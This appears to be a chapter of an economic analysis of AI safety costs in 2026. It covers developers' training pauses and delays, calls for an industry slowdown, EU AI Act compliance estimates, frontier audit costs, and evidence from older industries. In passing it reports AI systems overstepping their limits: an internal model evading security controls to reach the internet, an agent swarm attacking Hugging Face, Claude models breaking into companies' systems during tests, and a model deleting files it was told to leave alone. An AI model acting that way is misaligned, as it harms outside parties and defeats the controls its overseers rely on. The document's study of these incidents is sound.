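OpenAI restricted one feature of GPT-6 Astra instead of holding back the whole model. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. Such a restriction usually costs much less than a delay. For example, if advanced security work would bring in 2% of Astra's revenue, refusing it for a year loses 2% of a year's sales, while holding back the whole model for three months loses 25%, minus whatever customers spend on older models while they wait.

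Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. A company that cared only about profit might also hesitate to sell such a model, because customers don't want an agent that deletes files it was told to leave alone. OpenAI's net loss may have been small, since it gave up sales but avoided the refunds, lawsuits and lost trust that could have followed a release.

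### The training pauses of 2026

A company that postpones training also postpones the research that the finished model would have helped with. Frontier developers postponed training several times in the second half of 2026.

| Company and time | What it stopped or postponed | For how long | Aim or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
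| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Meeting the same stricter standards |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Better alignment and security |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Safety and security work |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | "A higher standard of safety" |

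OpenAI said in August that more capable models are also riskier to develop and test inside the company, in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It had learned this during a test in July, when a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. No customer was involved, so restricting customers' use would not have helped.

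OpenAI's September pause came after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic's summer pauses came after Claude models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI later wrote that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company also said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards. It therefore had to decide on the pause without knowing whether its rivals were pausing too, in which case it would lose little ground, or whether it could fall behind by as much as the length of the pause.

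How much a company loses from a pause depends on what else it can do in the meantime, as well as on how long the pause lasts. During two weeks without reinforcement learning, a company can use the same chips to serve customers or run other experiments, and its staff can prepare the next run. Anthropic stopped only the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, so the rest of its training could continue. A general halt such as OpenAI's in September leaves fewer alternatives. Neither company has published an estimate of the sales or progress it lost, so these pauses show that developers will accept some loss from delay, but not how much.

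### The call to slow down and Meta's answer

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

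Amodei proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed immediately to admitting evaluators but left the slowdown to an agreement, which Amodei said would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is probably because a company can admit a few evaluators without falling behind, but if it slows down alone, its rivals may overtake it.

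Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Musk said he agreed with Amodei, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. But Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. OpenAI was already doing this with Astra's cyber abilities. Withholding capabilities protects the public from customers who would misuse a model, but not from a model that escapes during a test.

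In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that developers have given evaluators less access than they promised, because full access would expose trade secrets and is expensive and inconvenient.

Many critics doubted that the industry would slow down. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the AI industry with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions for DNA research. It argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared falling behind China. Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, compares the situation to an arms race in which nobody wants to slow down first.

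Investors add to the pressure. When Amodei made his call, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that the companies needed to keep improving their models to justify their expected valuations. Others thought Amodei asked for too little. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024, told Mills that he doesn't believe AI can be scaled safely and that the top companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models.

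A slowdown also helps only if researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show researchers how dangerous agents behave. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month of delay is worth more to society than it was in 2023. It may also cost a developer more, because AI is advancing faster and more money depends on it.

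Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown and said it was up to each company to make its own technology safe, ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports. He gave the example of Meta's Muse model, whose release the company had delayed "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

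Zuckerberg argued that companies already have good reasons to do this, because people won't use an agent that ignores their instructions and a company is liable if its system causes harm. In the earlier formula, he is saying that $G$, the extra profit from customers who want safety, and $L$, the company's share of the harm, are both large. His argument is strongest for safety that customers notice. A customer whose agent reliably books the right flight has no reason to ask whether a more capable version might attack other companies during a test. Liability is also a weaker incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because no single company can pay for them.

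Meta's delay was longer than any delay of stated length that Anthropic or OpenAI announced in 2026, but it postponed a release rather than training. While a finished model waits for release, a company loses sales but can keep building stronger models. Zuckerberg also said that Meta had committed to putting most of its computing power into products for people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. That resembles what Kokotajlo wants, but a company could put 49% of its computing power into research and still meet the commitment.

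### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next Claude model from November to January, without waiting for an agreement to slow down (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

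Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to examine its data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks now bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did then.

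Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model would raise that by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost roughly $800 million in lost sales, plus the spending of any customers who leave for a rival in the meantime. But the release may slip by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's engineers can use the time to prepare better data or improve the training method.

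The announcement may also have included a delay that investors already knew about. Eleven days earlier, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in its prospectus that it postponed training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. If the two delays were separate, they total at least ten weeks.

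Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model for research on improving future models until two weeks have passed. Lotz reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The cost depends on how much the new model speeds up research. While researchers wait, they can continue with the old model. If research goes $s$ times as fast with the new model, a wait of $W$ days sets them back by

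$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days. For a model that makes research 20% faster, $s$ is 1.2 and a 14-day wait costs a little over two days. If the model doubles the speed of research, the wait costs seven. The rule therefore costs little now and would slow Anthropic most when AI was accelerating research most, which is the situation it is meant for.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. That would mean losing 10 to 15 days with the weaker model and 30 to 45 with the stronger one. Anthropic adopted a wait less than a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

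On the same day, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which it proposed limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before they went past each level of capability. OpenAI suggested defining the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and decided to publish its own progress on this measure even though rivals could learn from it. It also argued for shared standards so that progress can continue without "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

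News reports of the essay mention no new delay to match Anthropic's. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal does leave the important numbers unspecified. A limit that rises with confidence in safeguards will restrain a developer only if someone else decides how confident to be.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but the rise doesn't show whether investors welcomed or disliked the delay. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site, lists other reasons for the rise, including rumours of strong November sales, reports of a coming announcement about encryption, and the shares' addition to stock indexes, which makes funds that track those indexes buy them. If the other news alone would have lifted the shares by 19.5%, and the delay then took 3% off their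 value, they would still have closed up 15.9%.

### Why companies accepted the costs

Incidents explain the timing of most of the 2026 pauses. An incident raises a company's estimate of the danger and makes it harder to sell the product or reassure a regulator, so the company itself has more to gain from pausing. If developers pay for safety mainly after something has gone wrong, they are likely to respond too late to a danger that isn't preceded by smaller incidents.

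In his September essay, Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain by an incident of its own, because Amodei said there had been none. Nolan reports rumours that weekend that the company had found a way for AI to defeat encryption, but Anthropic hadn't confirmed them and some experts thought they were exaggerated or mistaken.

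Anthropic prefers to explain its safety choices as a matter of conviction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also told the CFR audience that Anthropic paid for about four years of early work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, without any commercial benefit, and published the team's results for others to use.

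Some of these sacrifices also bring the company a return. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which good practices attract employees and rivals copy them to compete for staff. He asks people who join because of a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few of these conversations, those companies become much more interested in it. If he is right, safety measures help with recruitment, and their net cost is lower than it looks. Thezvi points out that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

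Thezvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. The February change to its policy supports him, since the company gave up a promise whose burden it could not limit and later accepted a delay that it could end in January. People at Anthropic may sincerely care about safety and still have a limit to what they will give up for it. Kim reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September before his stock options vested and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He bore the cost of his decision himself, but a chief executive who slows a company down also has to answer to its investors and staff.

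The evidence that fear of liability motivates companies is weaker. Zuckerberg named liability as an incentive, and Mills reports that people who oppose a slowdown cite civil and criminal liability as a reason to expect safe products. But a company that paused for fear of a lawsuit would have a reason not to say so, because injured people could quote the statement in court. According to thezvi, Amodei asked lawmakers not to weaken existing liability or let companies escape it by complying with AI legislation. A company whose main fear was lawsuits would more likely have asked for protection from them.

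Critics suspect marketing. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI also "reads as a positioning statement", and a Homeland Security News Wire headline asks whether the September call was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. The call came as Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares. The November delay came after the sale, so it couldn't have helped raise that money, but it could have helped the company's reputation. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI developer, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day trading began, Nolan reports.

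A company that wanted only publicity would choose measures that sound impressive and require little sacrifice. The 14-day wait fits that description for now, but a six-week training delay fits it less well because the leading companies are so close. A measure can still be useful whatever the motive, since engineers with six more weeks to protect a model from theft can do the same work whether their employer wanted safety or good headlines.

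Critics also accuse large developers of wanting rules that will shut out smaller rivals. Amodei acknowledged in September that people had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or steering regulation to suit itself. The charge has an economic basis, because fixed safety costs take up a smaller share of a large developer's revenue. Testing and audits that cost $20 million a year would take up less than 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $35 billion, but 40% at one that earns $50 million.

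This applies to the laws Anthropic asks for, not to the delay it chose for itself, which gave its rivals time to catch up. It also depends on which developers a law covers. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly slow whoever was ahead, while a smaller company with a weaker model could carry on. Mandatory audits for every developer would protect the leaders much more.

### What the known cases leave out

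These cases can't show how often cost determines a company's decisions about safety, because the public hears about only some of those decisions. A company has good reason to publicize a sacrifice it made for safety, but little to gain from disclosing that it rejected a test as too expensive. Outsiders usually learn about such rejections only when an employee talks to a journalist.

Suppose a company pays for 50 safety measures in a year and rejects 100 because of their cost. It announces one in ten of the measures it pays for, and one in 20 of the rejections leaks. The public hears of five measures paid for and five rejected, and might conclude that the company rejects half of the safety measures it considers because of cost, when it actually rejects two-thirds. If only one rejection in 100 leaked, the public would hear of five measures paid for and one rejected, and the company would look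 very careful.

Some decisions leave nothing to leak; for example, a researcher who expects managers to refuse a three-month test may never propose it. Leaks also depend on a company's staff and culture, so a company with unhappy employees can look worse than one whose employees keep quiet. Most of the cases here come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish a lot and attract many reporters. These cases provide little evidence about Google or xAI and almost none about Chinese developers.

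Even in a known case, we can't tell what the company would have done if safety had cost less or its rivals had been further behind. OpenAI might have tested GPT-4o for only a week even without Google's conference, and a company that blames safety for a delay may also have had technical problems with its model. Evaluators working inside a company could record every proposed measure, its estimated cost and why it was accepted or rejected. That would allow a proper count of these decisions but, if thezvi is right, would require more access than developers have given so far.

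## What safety laws are estimated to cost

A law can require safety measures that companies would otherwise reject as too expensive. Before lawmakers pass one, officials usually estimate how much companies will have to spend to comply. The officials explain how they reached each figure, which companies rarely do in their announcements, but the figures are forecasts of spending.

The longest argument over cost estimates has been about the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the act in April 2021. The act bans a few uses of AI, but most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans.

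### How an estimate is built

In a study for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated what each requirement would cost. They listed the tasks each requirement would create, estimated how many minutes each task would take, and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour. Then they added purchases and extra staff. Human oversight, for example, takes 27 hours of setup and training, which costs €864. Software adds €500, and a tenth of a data scientist's time adds €6,400 a year, for a total of €7,764.

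The table gives the yearly cost for a system that cost €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Hours at €32 | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
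| All five | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Doubling the hourly wage would raise the total to €40,254. The guess about extra staff affects the total more. Renda and colleagues assumed that a system needs a fifth of a data scientist's time across all the requirements. If it needed half, the total would be €48,477.

Extending the estimate from one system to the whole EU required the number of AI systems, which nobody had counted. The study divided forecasts of total AI investment by €170,000, the assumed average cost of developing a system, which gave about 390,000 systems in 2025 under the higher forecast. If the average system actually cost twice as much to develop but the same amount to bring into compliance, there would be half as many systems and the total compliance cost would halve.

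Renda and colleagues then made two deductions from the estimated cost. The first was for required work that companies already do, such as checking that a product is accurate. They assumed that this could reduce a company's cost by at most half. They applied the full reduction to the IT industry, because it handles the most data, and assumed that other industries would catch up at different speeds, which gave an average reduction of 36% by 2025. The second deduction came from assuming that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk.

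| What the estimate covers | EU total for 2025, lower forecast | Higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems | €5.5 billion | €11.4 billion |
| Minus work that companies already do | €3.5 billion | €7.3 billion |
| High-risk systems only | €347 million | €726 million |

The last assumption changes the total most. The higher forecast would be €363 million if 5% of systems were high-risk and €1.1 billion if 15% were.

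Renda and colleagues left out outside lawyers and consultants because their fees vary too much between companies. The method also covers little besides development costs. In the Commission's public consultation, some people warned that human oversight could harm systems that must react very fast, for instance to avoid an accident. The €7,764 estimate for oversight doesn't account for any such harm.

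The European Commission's own figures were lower. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total at €100–500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. For a €170,000 system, 5% is €8,500, less than half of the €18,629 that Renda and colleagues reached after deducting existing work, partly because the Commission excluded some kinds of cost that they had counted. The Commission added another 2–5% for verification, while Renda and colleagues expected an outside examination to cost €16,800–23,000, or 10–14%.

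### The dispute over €31 billion

In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank, estimated a far higher cost of €10.9 billion a year by 2025.

CEPS, the think tank that had led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, without either deduction. The arithmetic supports this. The top row of the study's higher forecast adds up to €31.3 billion for 2021–25 without the deductions, compared with €2.4 billion after both. Most of the gap comes from counting every AI system instead of one in ten.

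Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that the industries on the high-risk list make up as much as 35% of the European economy. But the act covers only particular uses within those industries. CEPS pointed out that in education it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted. A school's timetabling software would not count. Even if 35% of systems were high-risk and no company already did any of the required work, the cost in 2025 would be €4 billion under the study's higher forecast, well below €10.9 billion.

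His worry about coverage was better founded than his estimate of the total cost. He noted that regulators could extend the high-risk list. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) also argued in *More Than Meets The AI* that the draft defined AI so broadly that it would regulate much ordinary software. A broad definition counts more systems as AI, so the total cost could rise even if the high-risk share stayed at 10%.

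Mueller also asked why a law is needed if companies already make their systems accurate and robust. A Commission official replied that people's safety and rights can't depend on companies' goodwill. Both points are compatible with a low average cost. A careful company would pay little because it already does most of what the act requires. A careless one would pay nearly the full 17%, so the average understates the cost to the companies the law is meant to change.

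Mueller also predicted that the act would cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller seems to have counted each euro spent on compliance as a euro not invested in AI. Investment might fall by less if customers paid part of the cost through higher prices, or by more if investors took their money elsewhere. A study published by the UK government similarly criticises compliance totals in general for leaving out price rises, uncertainty and any gain in consumers' trust.

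Neither side foresaw how long the law would take. The high-risk duties didn't apply between 2021 and 2025, so only companies that chose to prepare early spent money on complying with them in those years.

More recently, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE has put the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. This figure may come from Renda and colleagues, whose upper estimate for high-risk systems worldwide in 2025 was also €3.3 billion. Their figure for the EU was less than a quarter of that.

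### What the EU saves by waiting

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the changes to the act would save €297–433 million a year. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the whole package, including changes to rules on data and cybersecurity, would save €5 billion by 2029.

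More than half of the AI saving comes from removing the act's requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on governments to encourage such training. It assumed that 222,750 companies use AI and that each would save €1,000 a year, or €223 million in total. The number of companies comes from official statistics, but the €1,000 is little more than a guess. If the true figure were €100, the total saving would be €22 million. Mandarà and Gogni report in *Digital Omnibus On AI* that the European Parliament opposed the change and proposed keeping a lighter duty on companies.

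The Commission expected postponing the high-risk duties to save another €68–204 million. The technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and without them each company would have to work out the details for itself. In a survey, 20% of respondents expected this to raise their costs by over 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% a rise of 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission used an average of 34%, which matches the answers only if everyone who gave no figure expected no rise. The average among those who gave a figure is about 57%, which would put the saving at €113–340 million.

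The adopted law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties were due to begin. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The postponed duties for stand-alone systems include risk and quality management, technical documents, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessments, according to the industry federation FEDIL.

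The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, which would have saved a small amount, about €150,000 a year across the EU. De Smedt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus On AI* that the lawmakers' agreement of May 2026 restored that duty.

Postponement also has drawbacks, which the Commission did not quantify. It acknowledged that people might have to wait longer for the act to protect their rights, and judged this proportionate. Consumer groups and others had warned that delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A company that spent €300,000 to be ready by August 2026 gained no advantage over a rival that waited, so it may also wait before the next deadline.

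Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The delay gives companies more time, but most of the duties will still apply when it ends.

### What an audit would cost a frontier developer

The European estimates are of little use for predicting costs to frontier developers, because Renda and colleagues estimated costs for a €170,000 system, while the American state laws apply to companies that spend billions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly audits from 2028 for large developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

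A state's fiscal analysis of a bill usually counts the law's cost to the government, not to developers. But the European method can give a rough idea of what an audit costs a developer. Renda and colleagues estimate that, for a single system, the company spends 150 hours preparing documents at €32 an hour, and outside examiners spend 49 hours at €300–400 an hour. The examiners account for almost four-fifths of the €23,000 total, though they work only a quarter of the hours.

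Suppose, as an illustration rather than an official estimate, that ten auditors spend six months at a frontier developer. That is about 10,000 hours, or $5 million at $500 an hour. If the developer's engineers spend the same number of hours answering questions, at $300 an hour, the total is $8 million. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, so it takes in that much in about two hours. An audit ten times as expensive would cost about 0.2% of its revenue for the year.

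Delaying a release could cost a company much more than paying the auditors. Anthropic's revenue had grown to about $1.3 billion a week by the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each week of delay would cost about $130 million in sales, as much as 16 such audits. A yearly audit can take place while products stay on sale, but one that had to finish before every release would cost the company far more, even if the auditors charged the same.

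The cost of complying also depends on what companies promise. California requires large developers to follow the safety rules they publish, so a developer that publishes demanding rules takes on more work and more risk of a fine than one that promises little.

### Small companies and size thresholds

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they burden small companies most. The German AI association KIBV (2026) describes a small legal technology company that faces about 1,000 pages of rules, more than it can study systematically. At three minutes a page, reading them once would take 50 hours. A lawyer charging €400 an hour would bill €20,000, regardless of the client's size.

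The largest fixed cost in the European estimates is a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control how it builds and checks its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new one costs €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller combined the upper figures into a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business, about 40% of its yearly profits in his example. That figure covers only the first year, and the average over five years is €137,400 a year, or about 14% of the same profits. The company can also use the system for several products.

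The Commission excluded the cost of quality management from its estimate. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already have quality management. Mueller answered that this strengthened his case, because established companies would then pay little and new ones would pay the full price. He is right that an average for existing companies doesn't measure a newcomer's costs. If a start-up stays out of a market because the whole cost of entering outweighs what it hopes to earn there, a compliance total doesn't include that loss.

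Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small companies. With a $500 million revenue threshold, the $8 million audit would cost the smallest company covered 1.6% of its revenue, and a start-up below the threshold would pay nothing. Such a law puts incumbents at a disadvantage, which answers much of the accusation that large developers want regulation to keep rivals out. That answer is weaker if customers start demanding the same audits from every supplier, including exempt ones.

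A company's costs jump when its revenue crosses the $500 million threshold. With a 20% profit margin, it needs an extra $40 million in revenue to pay for an $8 million audit. It might hold back sales to stay just below the threshold, but few AI companies that expect to double in size would do so.

More seriously, revenue doesn't measure danger. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model while having nothing on sale. The Commission gave a similar reason for not exempting small companies from the AI Act, since a small software company can affect millions of people, but it did lighten their duties. Its Omnibus proposal extended simpler quality management from the very smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones, which the Commission expected to help about 7,000 more companies.

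### Making safety the cheaper choice

In the first race described earlier, a company gains 16.25 by cutting corners, whether its rival is careful or careless. If a law imposes an expected penalty above 16.25 for cutting corners, taking care becomes the better choice for both. Neither then pays the penalty, and each expects 47.5 instead of 37.5. A company might therefore sincerely ask for a law that binds it, provided the law also binds its rivals.

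The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If regulators catch half of all violations, the fine in the example must exceed 32.5. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but a week's delay could cost 10% of a week's revenue, or about $130 million at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. A company may publish a report to avoid such a fine, but it won't hold back a model for that reason alone. Regulators also need experts to catch violations. EU governments told the Commission that they struggle to hire people with AI skills because they compete with private companies for them, yet the Commission estimated the cost of new supervisors at €30 an hour.

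A uniform duty works only where the law applies. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, as the law firm Cooley explains, so a European company and an American one face the same rules there. But the Act doesn't bind a Chinese developer that sells only in China.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, has no penalties. It covers controls, audits and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but courts can't enforce any of it. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure, but keeps whatever it gains from doing less on safety. The audits could still help if they show each company that the others are complying.

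Under liability law, by contrast, the company decides which precautions to take and pays for the harm that follows. In the earlier example, the company would buy the $40 million measure if the law made it pay for more than 40% of the harm. But liability works only if victims can show who harmed them and if the company can pay. Lawmakers can require companies to carry insurance, although insurers may not be able to cover the largest disasters.

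A government can also pay part of the cost. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose doing this through the tax code in *Racing to Safety* (*SMU Law Review*, 2026). They argue that American politicians reject ordinary regulation because they think it would hold back only American companies, and that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. Their plan combines a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and rules that take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

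In the $40 million example, the company gains $20 million from the safety measure. A 55% credit would lower the measure's cost to $18 million, so the company would adopt it. The consumer incentives would raise $G$, the extra profit from customers who want safety, and the threat of losing tax benefits would work like a fine.

The government would also pay companies that would have adopted the measure anyway. If ten companies claimed the credit and six of them were in this group, taxpayers would spend $220 million to persuade the other four, or $55 million each. Work that companies would do anyway therefore makes a subsidy more expensive than it looks, whereas in the EU estimates it makes a law cheaper than it looks.

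Tax officials would also need to define safety research. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Anthropic's strict count of its research computing power gives a ratio of about 16 to 1, but in the invented breakdown given earlier, a looser definition more than quadrupled the safety share. Companies would have a financial reason to relabel existing product work as safety research.

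A credit for research spending also wouldn't make up for sales lost to a delay or customers lost because a model refuses harmless requests. It would help most with measures whose main costs are staff and computing power.

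## Evidence from older industries on cost pressure and safety

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and most have done so for just a few years. Researchers therefore can't compare hundreds of developers in good and bad financial years, as they can with airlines, factories and mines, where governments have counted accidents for decades. Even in those industries, it is hard to tell whether financial pressure makes companies less safe. An airline that loses money and neglects its aircraft, for example, may do both because it is badly run.

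### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in one year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the year before, because an accident can itself reduce profits. She also allowed for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected every airline, such as better aircraft.

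A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, which is one standard deviation in the data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. For an airline with 200,000 departures a year, that is one fewer accident every 20 years. The estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Rose then compared each airline with its own long-run average, and the link between profits and accidents became stronger and more certain. This suggests that profits affect safety, because one airline's accidents wouldn't vary with its profits if the only explanation were that some airlines have bad managers. Something else that changes over time could still be responsible. For example, an airline that expands too fast might lose money and overwork its crews in the same year.

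The link was clearest for the smaller airlines, while the six largest showed no clear effect on accidents. Rose also examined incidents, events that endangered a flight without causing serious harm. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents, but at large airlines higher margins were associated with more. Airlines report some incidents themselves, so a careful airline can report more than a careless one. Rose suggests that small and large airlines may differ because large ones can raise money more easily, or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, watches them more closely.

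In 1978 the United States began to let airlines choose their own fares and routes. Rose's accident data show no rise in risk after the change, despite the concern she describes that the airlines' good safety record had depended on the old economic rules. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force, so airlines competing on price still had to meet a legal minimum of safety. Accident rates fell by about 7% a year over the whole period, though they might have fallen faster without the added competition. Even so, the result counts against the claim that more competition always means more accidents.

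### Injuries when companies are short of money

A company that is short of cash may turn down even a safety measure that would pay for itself, because it must pay now and the benefits come slowly. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, looked for this effect in injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009. They matched 25,380 workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them.

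Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. They compared different years at the same workplace and allowed for trends in each industry and state. Injuries were linked to earlier debt but not to later debt, so the injuries probably didn't cause the borrowing. The link between injuries and cash flow, however, disappeared in the same-workplace comparison.

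They therefore studied three events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they compared the change in injuries at affected workplaces with the change at similar unaffected ones. The table gives the estimated effect of a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets, which is again one standard deviation.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Change in injury rate | Main weakness |
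|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Owner had foreign profits and gained cash | −8.7% | Less certain when comparing workplaces within the same industry |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Owner had large debts to repay and lost cash | +11.9% | The two groups already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price rises, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces whose owner also produced oil and gained cash | −8.4% | Only 150 affected workplaces, with 19 owners |

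The actual changes in cash were smaller than those assumed in the table. The tax holiday brought companies about 28% of the assumed amount, so it reduced injuries by only about 2.4%. Each event could have another explanation, but a single alternative explanation is unlikely to fit all three.

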